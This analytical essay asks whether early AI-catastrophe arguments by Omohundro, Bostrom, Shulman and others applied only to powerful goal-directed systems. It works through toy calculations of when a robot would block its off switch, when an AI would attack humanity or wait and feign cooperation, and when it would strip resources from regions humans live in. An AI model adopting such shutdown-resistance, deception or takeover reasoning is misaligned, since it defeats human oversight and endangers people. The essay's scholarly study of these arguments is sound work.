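# Did the early arguments for AI catastrophe apply only to powerful goal-directed systems? Omohundro, Yudkowsky, the 2012 tool-AI exchange and Bostrom

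## What is a capability-threshold clause, and how can one tell whether a text contains it?

Between 2007 and 2014, a few writers set out the arguments behind many later warnings that advanced artificial intelligence could destroy humanity. They all argued that a machine with a harmless goal may still do terrible harm, because almost any goal gives it a reason to keep running, gather resources and stop others from interfering. They had no such machine to examine, so they reasoned about hypothetical ones, and they often qualified the claim with phrases like "sufficiently advanced" or "a sufficient level of intelligence". Such a qualification is a capability-threshold clause if it limits a claim about dangerous AI to systems above some level of ability.

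People disagree about whether the old arguments ever covered today's systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the early writers, restated the case with Nate Soares in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, a page of the book's online supplement, they welcome a hint that good behaviours in a language model tend to occur together, but doubt that it matters much "when it comes to superintelligence". Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares answer every awkward finding this way, either by reinterpreting their past claims or because those claims were always vague enough to fit anything. People also credit the old texts with predicting how present-day systems behave. After hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face in 2026, Luke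 (2026), in *How prescient was the early AI safety community*, had a language model grade several of these texts for foresight. According to his summary of one of its assessments, which he had not vetted, some of the predicted drives have now appeared.

Whether such evidence counts for or against the early writers depends partly on what they claimed, and that is something one can check.

### The texts and their vocabulary

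Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist then at Self-Aware Systems in California, wrote the earliest papers in which these tendencies are the main subject. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that advanced systems of any design would show certain "drives", such as self-protection and the acquisition of resources, unless someone explicitly counteracted them. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote about the dangers of AI during the same years. His texts up to 2008 include a long book chapter on AI and global risk and many blog posts. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised Yudkowsky's institute and asked why developers could not build just a tool, meaning a program that calculates and displays options but has no goal of its own and does not carry any of them out. Yudkowsky replied to him. Nick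 Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, defended two theses in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and returned to them in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that a system's intelligence places almost no limit on which final goal it could have. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014) explains that everything else the agent does serves that goal. In Bostrom's examples, a brilliant machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or calculating the decimals of pi. The word "almost" allows for exceptions: a very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also notes that the thesis is about what is logically possible.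 It doesn't imply that giving a machine the goal one wants would be easy, or that any system will behave in a particular way.

The prediction comes from the instrumental convergence thesis. According to this thesis, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals because those goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Bostrom discusses self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology, and acquiring resources. The sand-counter illustrates most of these. It can't finish the count if someone dismantles it or rewrites its goal so that it cares about seashells, and more computers would let it check its total again. It has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it isn't intelligent enough to notice that reason, but it has to notice the reason, or at least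 behave as though it had, before acting on it.

Yudkowsky uses "optimizer" to mean a process that steers outcomes towards those ranking high in some ordering of preferences. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) measures the power of such a process by the fraction of possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the one it achieved. The smaller the fraction, the greater the power. If $N$ outcomes were possible and $n$ of them were at least as good as the one achieved, the power in bits is $\log_2(N/n)$. With 1,024 possible outcomes and only 4 at least as good as the result, that gives $\log_2 256$, or 8 bits. The scale rises gradually and has no threshold at which danger begins, so a writer who warns of a "powerful optimization process" still has to say how powerful.

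Bostrom uses "superintelligence" to mean an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. This definition sets a very high capability threshold relative to humans, but leaves open whether the intellect has goals. In the 2012 paper, Bostrom usually writes of a superintelligent *agent*, meaning one whose instrumental reasoning far exceeds any human's, and the word "agent" implies that it has goals.

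### Onset, harm and agency

"Sufficiently advanced" invites the question "sufficient for what?", and there are at least three answers that people run together.

One kind of capability threshold is the onset condition, which is what a system must be able to do before the dangerous tendency appears in it at all. A sand-counter that cannot represent its own off switch cannot plan to guard it. An onset condition can be quite modest. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of his 2008 conference talk, Omohundro (2009) requires "at least some ability to model the future effects of its actions" before a system will realise that later versions of itself will want to modify themselves.

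The harm condition is what a system must be able to do, relative to humans, before the tendency leads to catastrophe. A sand-counter that guards its switch but always loses to the caretaker meets the onset condition but falls far short of the harm condition. *Basic AI drives*, an entry in the wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, quotes his argument that matter and energy are useful whether you want a galaxy of happy beings or a galaxy of paperclips. He writes that this is "why we're worried about very powerful entities". A weak entity would have the same reason to want matter and energy, but Yudkowsky worries about powerful ones because they might get them.

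The final condition is agency, which requires that the system has goals and acts to achieve them, whatever its level of ability. A program that only forecasts erosion on Boracay has no reason to resist being switched off, however accurate its forecasts become. A system can also have goals without broad ability. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe the leading chess programs as goal-directed although they are "narrow AI", competent at only one thing. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, properly separates ability from agency. Her outline of the standard argument starts from superhuman systems, meaning systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human, and then gives "any given system is likely to be 'goal-directed'" as a separate premise with its own supporting reasons. One could therefore accept that superhuman systems are coming and still reject the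 premise that they are likely to be goal-directed.

Suppose an argument has a low onset condition and a very high harm condition, which seems to me a perfectly natural combination.

 

If an argument sets a capability threshold for catastrophe but not for the tendency to resist shutdown, it would lead one to expect present-day systems that resist shutdown clumsily and without lasting damage. The objection that "the argument was about far stronger systems" then applies only to the catastrophe.

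### Stated, presupposed or absent

There are three conditions to look for in each text, and the author's choice of adjectives doesn't settle whether they are there. A condition is *stated* if the author words it as a limit on the claim, as in "I claim this only of systems that can foresee their own shutdown". It is *presupposed* if the author never words it as a limit but a definition contains it or the inference fails without it. It is *absent* if the argument works just as well without it.

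Someone might argue that a machine that wants to count every grain of sand on Boracay will try to prevent its own shutdown, because it can't count once it is off. The argument doesn't explicitly limit which machines it covers, but it presupposes agency. Being unable to count gives the machine a reason to prevent shutdown only if it wants to count. The argument also presupposes some foresight, since the machine must recognize that shutdown would end the counting. It doesn't presuppose superhuman intelligence, because a fairly stupid machine can *try* to prevent its shutdown.

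If the conclusion adds "and nobody will be able to stop it", the machine must also be better than its opponents at something that matters, which is a harm condition the argument didn't need before. The test therefore has to be applied separately to each conclusion an author draws, because the same text can require great power for the conclusion in its last paragraph and very little for the one in its first.

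A definition can also introduce a condition implicitly. Muehlhauser and Salamon report that definitions of intelligence across the cognitive sciences converge on an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which they call the "optimization power" concept. Anyone who adopts that definition and then writes "a sufficiently intelligent machine" is referring only to machines with goals, even without using the word "goal". A reader who takes "intelligent" to mean "good at answering hard questions" will think the claim is much broader than it is.

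Deciding what an argument presupposes takes some judgement, because a sympathetic reader can rescue nearly any argument by adding a premise and claiming it was there all along. Philosophical Disquisitions (2012) is more honest about this. It credits Bostrom with two theses that he explicitly defends, then adds a third that is implicit in his discussion and labels it as the blogger's own interpolation. It is also sensible to add only the weakest premise that repairs the inference. If *some* foresight is enough for the sand-counter to see that its off switch matters to its goal, a reader is not justified in adding "superhuman foresight" because it would suit a later debate.

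It also helps to check the original wording, because summaries easily lose the clause. The LessWrong Wiki entry begins by calling a basic AI drive something that "most intelligences" will have. Two sentences later it refers to "sufficiently advanced AI systems", and by the end of the paragraph "all advanced AIs" will pursue these goals. Summaries can also add limits. The same entry says Bostrom attributes the convergent goals to any "recursively self-improving" intelligence, meaning one that repeatedly redesigns itself to be more capable, but his own thesis refers to "many intelligent agents" and doesn't mention self-improvement. Someone who knew the arguments only from this page could sincerely believe either that they had no threshold or that they had a high one.

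### "If" and "only if"

Most of the dispute depends on the difference between sufficient and necessary conditions. "If a system is powerful enough, it will do X" makes power a *sufficient* condition for X, which leaves open whether weaker systems will also do X. Limiting X to powerful systems requires making power a *necessary* condition, as in "a system will do X *only if* it is powerful enough."

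Suppose an engineer inspects an old bridge and reports that every lorry over 20 tonnes will damage it. A second engineer reports that only lorries over 20 tonnes will damage it. The reports sound alike, but a 25-tonne lorry that crossed without causing damage would disprove only the first, and a 10-tonne lorry that damaged the bridge would disprove only the second.

| What happens | "Every lorry over 20 tonnes will damage it" | "Only lorries over 20 tonnes will damage it" |
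|---|---|---|
| A 5-tonne lorry crosses and does no damage | Report doesn't cover it | As predicted |
| A 5-tonne lorry crosses and cracks the deck | Report doesn't cover it | Report is false |
| A 30-tonne lorry crosses and does no damage | Report is false | No conflict |
| A 30-tonne lorry crosses and cracks the deck | As predicted | No conflict |

A weak system that behaves well refutes neither the claim that a system is dangerous if it is powerful nor the claim that a system is dangerous only if it is powerful. People who say the early arguments were "only ever about far stronger systems" are therefore right that harmless weak systems don't count against those arguments, but the "if" claim is enough to show this. A weak system that misbehaves doesn't support the "if" claim, which doesn't cover weak systems, and it refutes the "only if" claim. Anyone who dismisses good behaviour because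 the systems were too weak must therefore dismiss bad behaviour for the same reason. And anyone who insists that the early writers confined the danger to powerful systems is attributing to them the claim that a misbehaving weak system would refute.

In everyday speech, people often take "if" to mean "only if". If a sign reads "Lorries over 20 tonnes will damage this bridge", the driver of a 5-tonne van will take it as permission to cross. That is reasonable, since the council would hardly have mentioned a weight if every vehicle were a danger. Bostrom's abstract contains a similar ambiguity. He writes that agents with many different goals will pursue similar intermediate ones "as long as they possess a sufficient level of intelligence". "As long as" can mean that sufficient intelligence is enough to produce this behaviour, or that the behaviour requires it. The grammar doesn't settle which,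 so one has to look at the reasons the author gives.

An argument that applies only above a threshold does not imply that everything below it is safe. Suppose the first engineer's calculation rests on how far the girders bend under load. It gives no reason to expect damage from a 5-tonne lorry, but such a lorry could still wreck the deck by dragging a steel plough across it. The same is true of conditions that an argument presupposes. If an argument that systems will resist shutdown depends on foresight, it gives no reason to expect resistance from a system without foresight, but something else might produce the same behaviour.

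Light lorries can still teach the engineer something, even though the report doesn't cover them. A gauge on the girders would show how much they bend under 5 tonnes, which is evidence about what 20 tonnes would do. How good that evidence is depends on whether the bending increases steadily with weight or suddenly gets worse. Barnett and colleagues allow for such evidence, since they apply the phrase "functionally unfalsifiable" to a theory that makes *no* testable predictions about earlier systems. An argument whose reasons come in degrees may well make some. Bostrom, for example, writes that, other things being equal, a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise its instrumental reasons. Weak systems therefore provide some evidence about this part of his argument, though only weak evidence.

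Omohundro writes in his abstract that the drives will appear in "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design". On its face, "sufficiently advanced" limits the claim to systems above some level of capability. But his opening example is a chess robot, which would be an odd choice if he meant to warn only about the most powerful machines.

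## Did Omohundro limit the basic AI drives to powerful systems?

Omohundro (2008) opens the introduction of *The Basic AI Drives* by asking whether building a chess-playing robot could cause any harm. He answers that the robot will be dangerous "unless it is designed very carefully". He predicts that, without special precautions, it will resist being shut down, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. He attributes this behaviour to "the intrinsic nature of goal driven systems" rather than to explicit programming. He doesn't require the robot to be brilliant at chess or anything else.

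Soon afterwards, Omohundro lists the architectures that researchers had tried, including neural networks, genetic algorithms, theorem provers and fuzzy logic, and writes that his arguments apply to any of them "as long as they are sufficiently powerful". He includes a similar condition, "sufficiently advanced", in the abstract. He doesn't say how powerful a system must be, so readers have to infer the threshold from the rest of the argument.

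### How powerful is "sufficiently powerful"?

Omohundro uses both phrases while discussing architecture. He wanted people working with neural networks or genetic algorithms to see that the argument covered their designs too, and he was right to expect resistance. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, recalls critics telling him that the argument "only applies to systems built on logic", or only to systems that evolved. The sentence about architectures is mainly meant to widen the claim, while "sufficiently powerful" excludes trivial programs. Without that qualifier, he would be predicting that even a forty-line genetic algorithm for designing an antenna would try to preserve itself.

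Omohundro's definition of AI gives a better idea of the threshold. He defines an AI as a system of any design that has goals and tries to accomplish them by acting in the world. Karnofsky complained about this definition in 2012, understandably for someone interested in tools, since it excludes a program that only displays its calculations. Omohundro assumes agency here without stating it outright, though the phrase "goal driven systems" in his opening paragraph comes close.

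"If an AI is at all sophisticated", Omohundro writes, it can look ahead to some extent, foresee the results of its actions, and choose the ones it believes most likely to meet its goals. "At all" sets a very low standard. A warehouse robot that plans a path around a fallen box meets it, at least for that task. Omohundro never writes that "sufficiently powerful" means no more than this, so a reader could argue that he meant something stronger. But his reasons for expecting the drives never depend on the machine being smarter than people, and if he had meant "superhuman", his claim wouldn't have covered the example that opens his paper.

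Omohundro gave his 2008 talk at a conference on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle many kinds of task. He made his claim about "almost every sufficiently powerful AI system" and said this included "all the systems we have discussed at this conference". Taken literally, this means that the research systems of 2008 were already powerful enough. But shortly afterwards he asks what such systems will do "once they get sufficiently powerful", which implies that they weren't there yet. He also claims that systems will converge on a certain architecture by learning and improving themselves, which takes time. He probably meant that systems built on these designs would develop the drives once they became powerful enough, without predicting that any prototype would soon resist being switched off.

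### What a system needs for each step

Omohundro starts with a system that has goals and argues in turn that it will tend to improve itself, adopt an explicit utility function, protect itself and acquire resources. The abilities the system needs vary greatly between these steps.

A system that can act can sometimes change its own software or hardware. A better algorithm helps with every later task, so a goal-seeking system has an unusually strong reason to look for one. But acting on that reason takes more than a little foresight, because the system has to represent its own program as something it could change and predict roughly how a change would affect its results. Omohundro thinks that virtually every system will have a strong drive to model itself. Every such system would certainly have a reason to, but it can't recognize that reason if it doesn't represent itself as running on a program.

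Omohundro assumes a much more capable system when he considers how people might forbid self-improvement. If they used the operating system to keep the machine away from its own code, it would treat the barrier as a problem to solve. If they gave it a kind of revulsion against changing itself, it might build a second system to do the forbidden computations, or add a new layer of software on top of the old one and modify only that. These workarounds require programming skill close to that of the machine's designers. Omohundro says that barriers won't work well "if the system is truly intelligent and powerful", which is the closest he comes in the talk to stating a condition for harm. A much less capable system could have the same reason to get around the barrier but fail to do it.

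Omohundro next turns to utility functions, which assign each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is. An agent maximizes *expected* utility if it picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average of those numbers. Programmers may at first leave a machine's goals implicit in a complicated algorithm. Omohundro argues that a machine that expects its successors to modify themselves should state those goals explicitly, or the successors may end up pursuing different ones.

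He also argues that the machine will want its preferences to be consistent. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will drive in circles, burning fuel without any gain. According to the theorem he relies on, an agent can avoid every loss of this kind only if it behaves as though it were maximizing expected utility. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, describes a bird that attacked its own reflection in his family's car bumper for hours every day for a month. Evolution had never had occasion to remove that weakness. A self-improving machine would look for such weaknesses in advance, including ones that nobody had yet exploited. To do this, it would have to inspect its own decision-making in situations it has never met, which would be difficult for a chess robot.

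This step requires an incentive to become consistent as well as the ability. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *AI prediction case study 5*, note that the theorem doesn't imply that an inconsistent agent will be *driven* to become consistent. People fall for extended warranties, but they don't generally lose money repeatedly to the same blatant trick, so the pressure to be perfectly rational is weak. An agent that doesn't yet maximize utility might also decide that starting to is too risky, because it would permanently lose anything it forgot to include in its utility function. The step works best in a competitive environment, where others will exploit the agent's mistakes.

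The chess robot has the same reason as the sand-counter to stay switched on. To protect itself, it needs only a goal that extends into the future, some understanding that people can turn it off, and some way to prevent that. It doesn't need to rewrite itself or have consistent preferences. Its preferences among three openings could be circular, and it could still prefer any game to none.

A system needs slightly more understanding to protect its goal, since it must recognize that someone could change what it is trying to do. Omohundro lists three exceptions to this drive to protect the goal. An agent might have an unusual goal that refers to its own stored utility function, so that altering the function could be the best way to achieve the goal. Storing the function might take up too much memory. Or the agent might add a desire for revenge and let its rivals know, so that they leave it alone.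 None of these exceptions exempts a system for not being powerful enough.

The last drive is to acquire resources. Omohundro names space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work), and argues that having more of them helps with almost any goal. This behaviour grows with the system's knowledge. For example, a robot that knows about wall sockets has a reason to look for one. In his 2007 talk, Omohundro says the chess machine would want to build a spaceship because most resources are in space, especially if its time horizon is very long. The system's indifference to who gets hurt comes from having a goal that includes nothing about other people, so it doesn't depend on the system's ability.

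Armstrong and his co-authors divide the thesis into a weak claim, that an AI of some generic design could have these drives, and a strong claim, that it very likely would. They accept the weak claim as nearly certain. They challenge the strong claim by pointing to humans, who have goals and plenty of foresight but often don't try to become more rational. One of their examples is the Puritan John Cotton, who warned that learning and wit made people fitter to act for Satan. They say that defending the strong claim requires assuming either that superintelligent AIs would have different motivations from many humans, or that humans made superintelligent would also develop the drives.

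The counterexamples from Armstrong and his co-authors count much more against the self-improvement and rationality steps than against self-protection, since people who distrust learning still tend to get out of the way of a cart. Armstrong and his co-authors, not Omohundro, also brought superintelligence into the argument, to repair it. They describe Omohundro's example as "a superintelligent chess computer", but his introduction mentions only a chess-playing robot. Someone who knew the argument only from their summary would reasonably think it applied only to very intelligent systems.

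### What Omohundro wrote before and after 2008

A year earlier, Omohundro had instead drawn the boundary at self-improving systems. Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, attributes four drives to them: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. In his Summit talk the same year, he defines a self-improving system as one that understands its own behaviour and can change itself for the better. That is a demanding condition, but he drops it almost at once, saying that any system that acts rationally will want to improve itself, "so this discussion actually applies to all AIs".

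The reasoning here is circular because self-improvement is supposed to make systems rational, and rationality is supposed to make them want to improve themselves. This doesn't explain why a system that starts with neither would develop either. The 2008 paper avoids the problem by starting from systems that merely seek goals, which can see the benefit of a faster algorithm without being rational in the economist's sense.

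In the 2007 talk, Omohundro also makes clear that a system can have the drives without being stronger than its rivals. He imagines a weak system that a stronger one might attack for its energy. The weak system could scramble its energy in a way that only it knows how to undo, and throw away the key if attacked. The attacker would gain nothing, so it would do better to trade. The weak system still protects itself, and its weakness affects only how it does so.

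He says much less about how strong a system must be to cause a catastrophe. In the abstract of the 2007 paper, he warns that the worst of these traits "could bring widespread destruction". That presupposes a system capable of such harm, but he doesn't say what would make a system capable of it.

Omohundro used the words "advanced" and "powerful" less after 2008. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) gives the example of "a simple autonomous system with a concrete goal", a *rational* chess robot that wants to win as many games as possible against good players. If this robot believes that the roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it will have a reason to stop him permanently, and nothing in its goal counts against murder. Omohundro mentions "sufficient power" later, after the robot example, as the point at which a system should come close to the best behaviour its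 resources allow. He also says that weak systems might accept changes to their goals. A very poor one might let a marketer adjust its goals in return for payment, and a defeated military system would rather accept some changes to its goals than be destroyed.

In the abstract of a keynote talk, *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, Omohundro attributes the drives to "autonomous systems with simplistic goals". For the argument not to apply to a machine, the machine would need better goals or less autonomy. Making it less capable wouldn't obviously help.

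In his 2012 work on rational systems, Omohundro ranked designs by their computing resources. With almost no computing power, the best design is a machine that always takes the same action. With a little more, it is one that responds directly to what it senses. As computing power increases further, the best designs are simple learning systems, then systems that build models of their environment and reason about them, and eventually systems that can redesign themselves completely.

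Omohundro could easily have used this ranking to limit the drives to systems that reason about a model of the world, but he held that they apply almost as strongly to systems with limited resources as to fully rational ones. He pointed to insects that expertly avoid predators although their responses are fixed in advance. An insect needn't foresee its own death to flee, because natural selection has already favoured insects that do. A machine could likewise protect itself if its designers, or whatever process shaped it, selected for that behaviour. The selection would then explain the behaviour, rather than the machine's own reasoning about its goals.

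By 2016, Omohundro had dropped the qualifier about ability. He argued in one sentence that if your goal is to play good chess, and you can't play once you are turned off, you should try to prevent being turned off. He reported that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble understanding this. Omohundro applied the same logic to companies, committees, insect hives and bacteria, and exempted only a few "perverse" goals, such as the goal of turning yourself off.

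Because the 2016 sentence uses "should", it describes what a chess player has reason to do, however intelligent the player is. The 2008 paper is about what systems *will* do, so it needed a qualifier that the 2016 sentence does not need.

### A robot, its switch and some arithmetic

Other writers later built formal models of the drives, but a small example shows what the self-protection step depends on. Suppose a robot's goal is to play as many games of chess as possible. It would play 100 more if left on, but there is a 50% chance that its owner will switch it off before it plays any of them. It could block the switch, but that would take the time of 5 games.

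If the robot does nothing, it can expect $0.5 \times 100 = 50$ games. If it blocks the switch, it gets $100 - 5 = 95$, so it blocks the switch even though its goal contains nothing about survival. More generally, suppose the robot expects $N$ games if it stays on, the chance of shutdown is $p$, and blocking the switch loses it $c$ games. Blocking is then worthwhile whenever $pN > c$, and here $pN = 50$ and $c = 5$.

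Small changes to the setup have very different effects.

| Version of the robot | Games it expects if it does nothing | Games it expects if it tries to block | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| It knows about the switch and can certainly block it | 50 | 95 | Blocks |
| Its attempts to block succeed only one time in ten | 50 | 52.25 | Tries to block |
| The same, but a failed attempt makes the owner switch it off for certain | 50 | 9.5 | Leaves the switch alone |
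| The switch is missing from its model of the world | 100 | 95 | Leaves the switch alone |
| Blocking is missing from its list of possible actions | 50 | (not an option) | Leaves the switch alone |

In the second row, the robot is fairly weak but still tries to resist. If its attempts succeed with probability $s$, trying is worth $95 \times (0.5 + 0.5s)$ games, which exceeds 50 when $s$ is above about 5%. The robot can therefore have a reason to resist even when it is weaker than its owner.

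The third row shows that relative power can matter. If a failed attempt guarantees shutdown, trying is worth only $95s$, and the robot should try only if its chance of success is better than 53%. A weak robot would leave the switch alone because it expects to fail, although it would still prefer that nobody press it. Whether a robot needs power before it *visibly* resists therefore depends on how the owner responds to failed attempts.

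In the fourth row, the robot is in as much danger as before but has no information about it, so by its estimate blocking would lose 5 games and gain nothing. In the last row, it can predict exactly what will happen but can't prevent it. In both cases, its behaviour no longer shows a drive to protect itself.

A robot that doesn't know about its switch will leave it alone however well it plays chess. Suppose the robot counts wins instead of games, and practice raises its winning rate from 50% to 90%. Every number in the table rises in the same proportion, so every comparison comes out as it did before.

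### The trouble with chess programs

Real chess programs beat every human player, yet they don't try to stop anyone from switching them off. They look like a counterexample to the claim that a harmless goal plus enough ability produces self-protection. Broersen made a version of this objection in 2018 in *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”*, a post on the blog of the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project.

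Broersen first denies that present programs have goals. In his view, the designers of a chess program have the goal of winning, and the program searches through possibilities in the way they specified. But he accepts talk of a program's goals as a useful shorthand, and his main argument doesn't depend on this denial. Designers define a program's goal relative to a search space, the set of possibilities the program can consider. For a chess program, these are the moves and positions of chess. Neither cutting the power nor stopping someone from cutting it is a chess move. He concludes that more computing power can't lead the program to prevent a shutdown, because its goal has no meaning outside the game.

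This is the robot whose model doesn't include the switch and whose options don't include blocking it. A faster processor lets it look further ahead in the game, but none of the moves it considers involves the plug. Learning to improve itself won't help either, because it represents only chess positions, not its own code. If "sufficiently powerful" means "sufficiently good at the task" or "running on enough hardware", then chess programs refute the 2008 claim.

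Omohundro's best reply is that he meant a different kind of system. His definition requires an AI to act in the world and foresee what its actions lead to, and an ordinary chess program does this only on the board. His example was a robot, which presumably also acts beyond the board. This reply is fair for the 2008 paper but weaker for the 2007 talk, where he has a programmer "writing a chess program" that turns out to be protecting itself from shutdown. He would have to say that he was imagining an unusual chess program, one that models the computer it runs on and the people who might turn it off. He could have told his audience this, since most of them must have been picturing an ordinary one.

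Broersen anticipated this kind of reply and says it begs the question. He argues that a program will naturally find tactics outside chess if its designers let it search there. If you teach chess to a military drone that can identify and kill combatants, he writes, you shouldn't be surprised when it kills its opponent.

In saying so, he concedes a good deal to Omohundro, who claimed that the harmful behaviour would appear without anyone programming it in. That is still true of the drone. Its makers gave it a goal and a wide range of actions, and the murder follows from the two together. Omohundro begs the question only if he also assumes, without argument, that people will build systems with such a broad view of the world.

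Omohundro's ranking of designs by computing resources gives him part of an argument that power matters indirectly, by affecting which systems designers choose to build. More computing power doesn't turn a chess program into a system that models its surroundings. But when computing is cheap, a designer can afford a system that builds a broad model of its environment and reasons about it, and for many jobs that system will do better.

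So chess programs lack the required breadth. A system must have a model of the world that includes its own shutdown, and some action that would affect that shutdown. This is still an onset condition, but skill at the task is a poor measure of it. A robot that plays chess badly could meet it if it knows that unplugging it would turn it off. Breadth can be called a kind of power, as in the "optimization power" concept of intelligence. "Sufficiently powerful" is defensible on that definition, but then the strongest chess program in the world isn't very powerful, and few readers would take the phrase that way.

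Whether people build broad systems with simple goals is an empirical question. Chess is a bad guide to it, because a program can play superb chess without representing anything except the game. A self-driving car, however, has to represent itself as an object that can be damaged, and it has to represent the people around it. In the abstract of his keynote, Omohundro lists self-driving vehicles and military drones among the technologies that will lead people to build autonomous systems.

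## What did the first follow-ups to Omohundro add about when the drives become dangerous?

Omohundro explained at length why a machine would seek more resources, but said little about when it would fight people for them. Carl Shulman was one of his earliest readers, and Omohundro said in his 2008 talk that he had made several additions to his paper because of comments, particularly Shulman's. Two years later, in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Shulman (2010) asked when an AI with these drives would start a conflict with humanity.

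### When would an AI attack?

An AI-generated abstract of Shulman's paper outlines his argument. A very powerful AI that doesn't care about humans might attack them because it expects to win. An AI that could plausibly but not confidently threaten humanity is less likely to win, so it has less motive to try. The AI's choice depends mainly on how the expected utility of cooperating compares with that of attacking, allowing for both success and failure.

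This is simple to write down. Let $C$ be the value to the AI of cooperating, $S$ the value of a successful attack, $F$ the value of a failed one, and $p$ the chance of success. Attacking is the better choice if

$$pS + (1-p)F > C, \quad \text{which means} \quad p > \frac{C-F}{S-F}.$$

Suppose the sand-counter can count 60 beaches if it cooperates with people and 100 if it takes over, and that people will scrap it if it tries and fails. It should attack only if its chance of success is above 60%. If its chance is 30%, it doesn't attack, because it prefers 60 certain beaches to a 30% chance of 100. Someone who considered only its ability would wrongly put the risk of a takeover at 30%.

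| Situation | Beaches if it cooperates | Beaches if it wins | Beaches if it loses | Attacks if its chance of winning is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 60 | 100 | 0 | 60% |
| People offer it a better deal | 90 | 100 | 0 | 90% |
| People let a defeated machine keep a few beaches | 60 | 100 | 30 | 43% |
| People plan to scrap it soon anyway | 10 | 100 | 0 | 10% |

Shulman's suggestions for reducing the risk belong in the second row. If nobody can build a robustly safe AI, developers could still build one whose demand for resources is easy to satisfy. People could also credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what the AI gets by cooperating and what it would get by winning. The commitment has to be credible because a machine that expects people to break their promise is in the last row, where even a 15% chance of winning is enough to justify an attack. A machine's weakness therefore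 protects people much less when the machine has little to lose.

Shulman's abstract compares cooperation with aggression, but a machine could also wait. If the sand-counter expects its chance of winning to rise from 30% to 80% next year, attacking then would be worth 80 beaches, provided that it is still running and nobody has changed its goal. Ignoring whatever it counts in the meantime, waiting is better than cooperating for good if it has more than a 75% chance of ending the year still running with the same goal. While it waited, it would behave exactly like a machine that had decided to cooperate, as in Bostrom's later "treacherous turn".

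The sand-counter wants beaches just as much in every row of the table. Shulman therefore separates the drives from the conflict they might cause, and he specifies the condition for harm more fully than Omohundro did. The AI must be strong enough, relative to humans, that it can expect to gain more by attacking than by peaceful means. Shulman doesn't say how capable a system must be to acquire the drives, because his question is about AIs that already have them.

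### A model of taking resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, tried to put mathematics behind Omohundro's argument. Their model works as follows.

1. The world consists of separate regions, each of which is in some state.
2. The agent has a stock of resources and divides it among the regions. What it can do in a region depends on the resources it puts there.
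3. Its actions change the states of the regions, and also use up or produce resources.
4. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region and adds the values up.
5. Of all the plans it has the resources to carry out, it follows one with the highest total.

"Resources" can include technology as well as energy and matter. The regions affect one another only through the agent's stock of resources, so the question is what happens to a region whose state the agent doesn't care about.

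Suppose the sand-counter's world is a beach and a village, and it cares only about how many grains it counts on the beach. It can count 1,000 grains with what it has, or 1,300 if it also uses the village's generator. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan a "cheap lunch" if it returns any resources it borrows and produces extra, as building solar panels eventually does. They prove that if a cheap lunch in the village provides the resources to do better on the beach than the agent otherwise could, *every* optimal plan takes resources from the village.

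They also prove that caring a little about the village isn't enough to prevent this. If the best and worst states of the village differ by the equivalent of 200 grains, the 300 extra grains still outweigh anything the agent could lose there. If they differ by 400, the theorem doesn't settle what the agent will do.

This result is weaker than it may sound, because what every optimal plan takes from the village might be a generator the villagers need or just a few cans from their bins. To show something closer to Omohundro's warning, Benson-Tilsen and Soares add a toy example, the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit, which ruins it permanently but yields a unit of energy, or spend a unit to flip a bit.

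If the region the agent cares about contains three 0s and it has no other fuel, it can burn one, flip another, and finish with a single 1. If it also has a three-bit region it doesn't care about, it burns all three of those bits and finishes with three 1s in the first region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares ask the reader to imagine that humans live in one of the regions. More generally, as long as there are enough 0s elsewhere, the agent burns all or all but one of the bits in any region it doesn't care about. If it does care about a region, it still changes it, setting bits to 1 or burning them until at most one 0 remains.

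### What their agent has to be able to do

Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer several people who thought powerful machines would be peaceful, including Mark Waser and J. Storrs Hall, who had argued that trade and cooperation are also useful for almost any goal, so intelligent machines would behave ethically. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that an agent will trade with humans if that is the easiest way to get resources from them. But they think it is reasonable to assume that trading is easiest only if the machine is "not much more powerful than the human race in aggregate". If the machine can get far more by rearranging the region where humans live, and humans can't stop it, it will do that instead.

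They state this harm condition openly, and it closely matches Shulman's. They measure the machine's power against that of all humans together. They respond similarly to Frank Tipler's suggestion that resources are so abundant that machines would leave humanity alone. More energy elsewhere gives an agent no reason to ignore the energy here, since it can take both. Stripping the Earth would have to use more resources than it yields, which they find hard to believe because each square metre of land gets on the order of $10^7$ joules of sunlight a day. But the resources needed surely depend on whether people can fight back, and a weak machine might well need more than it would gain.

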